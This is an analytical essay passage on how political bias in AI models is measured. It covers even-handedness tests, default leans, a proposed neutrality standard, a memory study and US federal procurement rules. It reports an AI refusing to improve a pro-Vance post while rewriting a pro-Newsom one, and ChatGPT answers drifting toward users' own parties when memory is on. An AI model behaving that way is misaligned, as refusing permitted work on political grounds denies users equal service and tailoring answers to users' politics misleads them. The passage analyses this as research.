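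Seven months later, Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest even-handedness score and the highest refusal rate in Anthropic's comparison. The results may be compatible, since a model can answer questions without strong opinions and still write more thorough essays for one side, and it may refuse requests for persuasion more often than questions. But the contrast is a good reason not to rely on a company's account of its own model when the company also chose the prompts and the measure.

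### Equal help and a balanced default

A model can serve left- and right-leaning requests almost equally well and still lean to one side by default. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed on 94 per cent of Anthropic's paired requests, yet it leans left by default. Grok 4 scored 96 per cent, but American readers in late summer 2025 rated Grok's answers the most left-slanted of the major models.

These results are compatible because each paired prompt assigns the model a side. When a user requests the case for gun control, the model doesn't have to decide whether gun control is a good idea, so its default lean has little opportunity to affect the answer. Conversely, a model might give balanced answers to open questions but write stronger essays for one side because its training text contained better examples of that side's arguments.

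Whether a model's default lean or its ability to argue either side evenly matters more depends on the use. Students who have to argue an assigned side need equally good help whichever side they get. Someone who asks an open question about immigration without knowing the usual positions depends on the model's default. Anthropic wants Claude to help both sides equally and to avoid volunteering political opinions, but the even-handedness score mostly covers requests to argue an assigned side.

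Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a standard for answers to open, controversial questions, which he calls maximum equal approval. Under this standard, the best answer is the one that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, provided that the same percentage of each side approves. An answer that 90 per cent of Democrats but only 50 per cent of Republicans approved of would count as biased, even if a model grader found no fault with it.

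Taken literally, the equality condition can favour an answer that fewer people on both sides approve of. Suppose 70 per cent of each side approve of one answer, while 90 per cent of Democrats and 75 per cent of Republicans approve of another. The condition would select the first. Allowing a small gap between the sides would avoid this, but somebody would have to decide how large a gap to allow.

### Real accounts

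Nearly all of these tests use conversations with no history, while many people use assistants with memory turned on. Just before the November 2026 midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked it the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), reports the preliminary results. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer on a seven-point scale without being told whether memory was on.

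With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on the scale, toward the user's own party relative to the answers the same person got without memory. That figure combines Democrats and Republicans, so it doesn't show whether one party's users got a larger shift. This accommodation is small compared with the effect of a stated party label. The judges found only two outright recommendations of a candidate in ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised.

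Users who suspect unequal treatment often test for it themselves with paired requests. In September 2026, the conservative publicist Erica Knight asked ChatGPT to improve two promotional posts, one about Vice President JD Vance and one about Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California. According to *Watch as AI Model Refuses Request to Help JD Vance*, an article in the conservative outlet The Western Journal, ChatGPT declined to strengthen the endorsement of Vance and offered to make the post neutral, but it rewrote the Newsom post as praise.

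If this happened regularly, it would be a clear case of unequal service and would count as a political refusal under OpenAI's own scheme. But one exchange per politician isn't enough to distinguish a political rule from random variation. A proper test would use posts that differ only in the politicians' names and parties, and repeat each one many times.

### The federal neutrality rules

Since July 2025, neutrality has also been a condition for selling language models to the US government. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* directs agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily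 see them. In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts and to update their procedures by March 2026.

The order applies to government purchases, not to what companies offer the public. It lets vendors disclose any ideological judgements through documents such as system prompts and evaluations, so tests like Anthropic's have commercial as well as scientific value. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised its test while the administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI".

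The case for such a rule is that agencies serve citizens of every party and should not pay for a tool that favours some of them. A government can set requirements for what it buys, as any customer can, and a vendor that dislikes the terms can decline the contract. The vendor also wouldn't need to change its main product. Anthropic says system prompts substantially affect Claude's answers, so a vendor could use one to supply a more strictly neutral version for official use.

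The main objection is that nobody has settled what the rule requires. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would pass a test of whether it helps both sides equally but fail a test of whether its default answers are balanced. Officials, who work for whichever party is in power, could therefore largely determine whether a model passes by choosing the test. The order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma but names no right-wing equivalent, so a company that wants federal contracts may conclude that moving its model to the right is safer than making it neutral.
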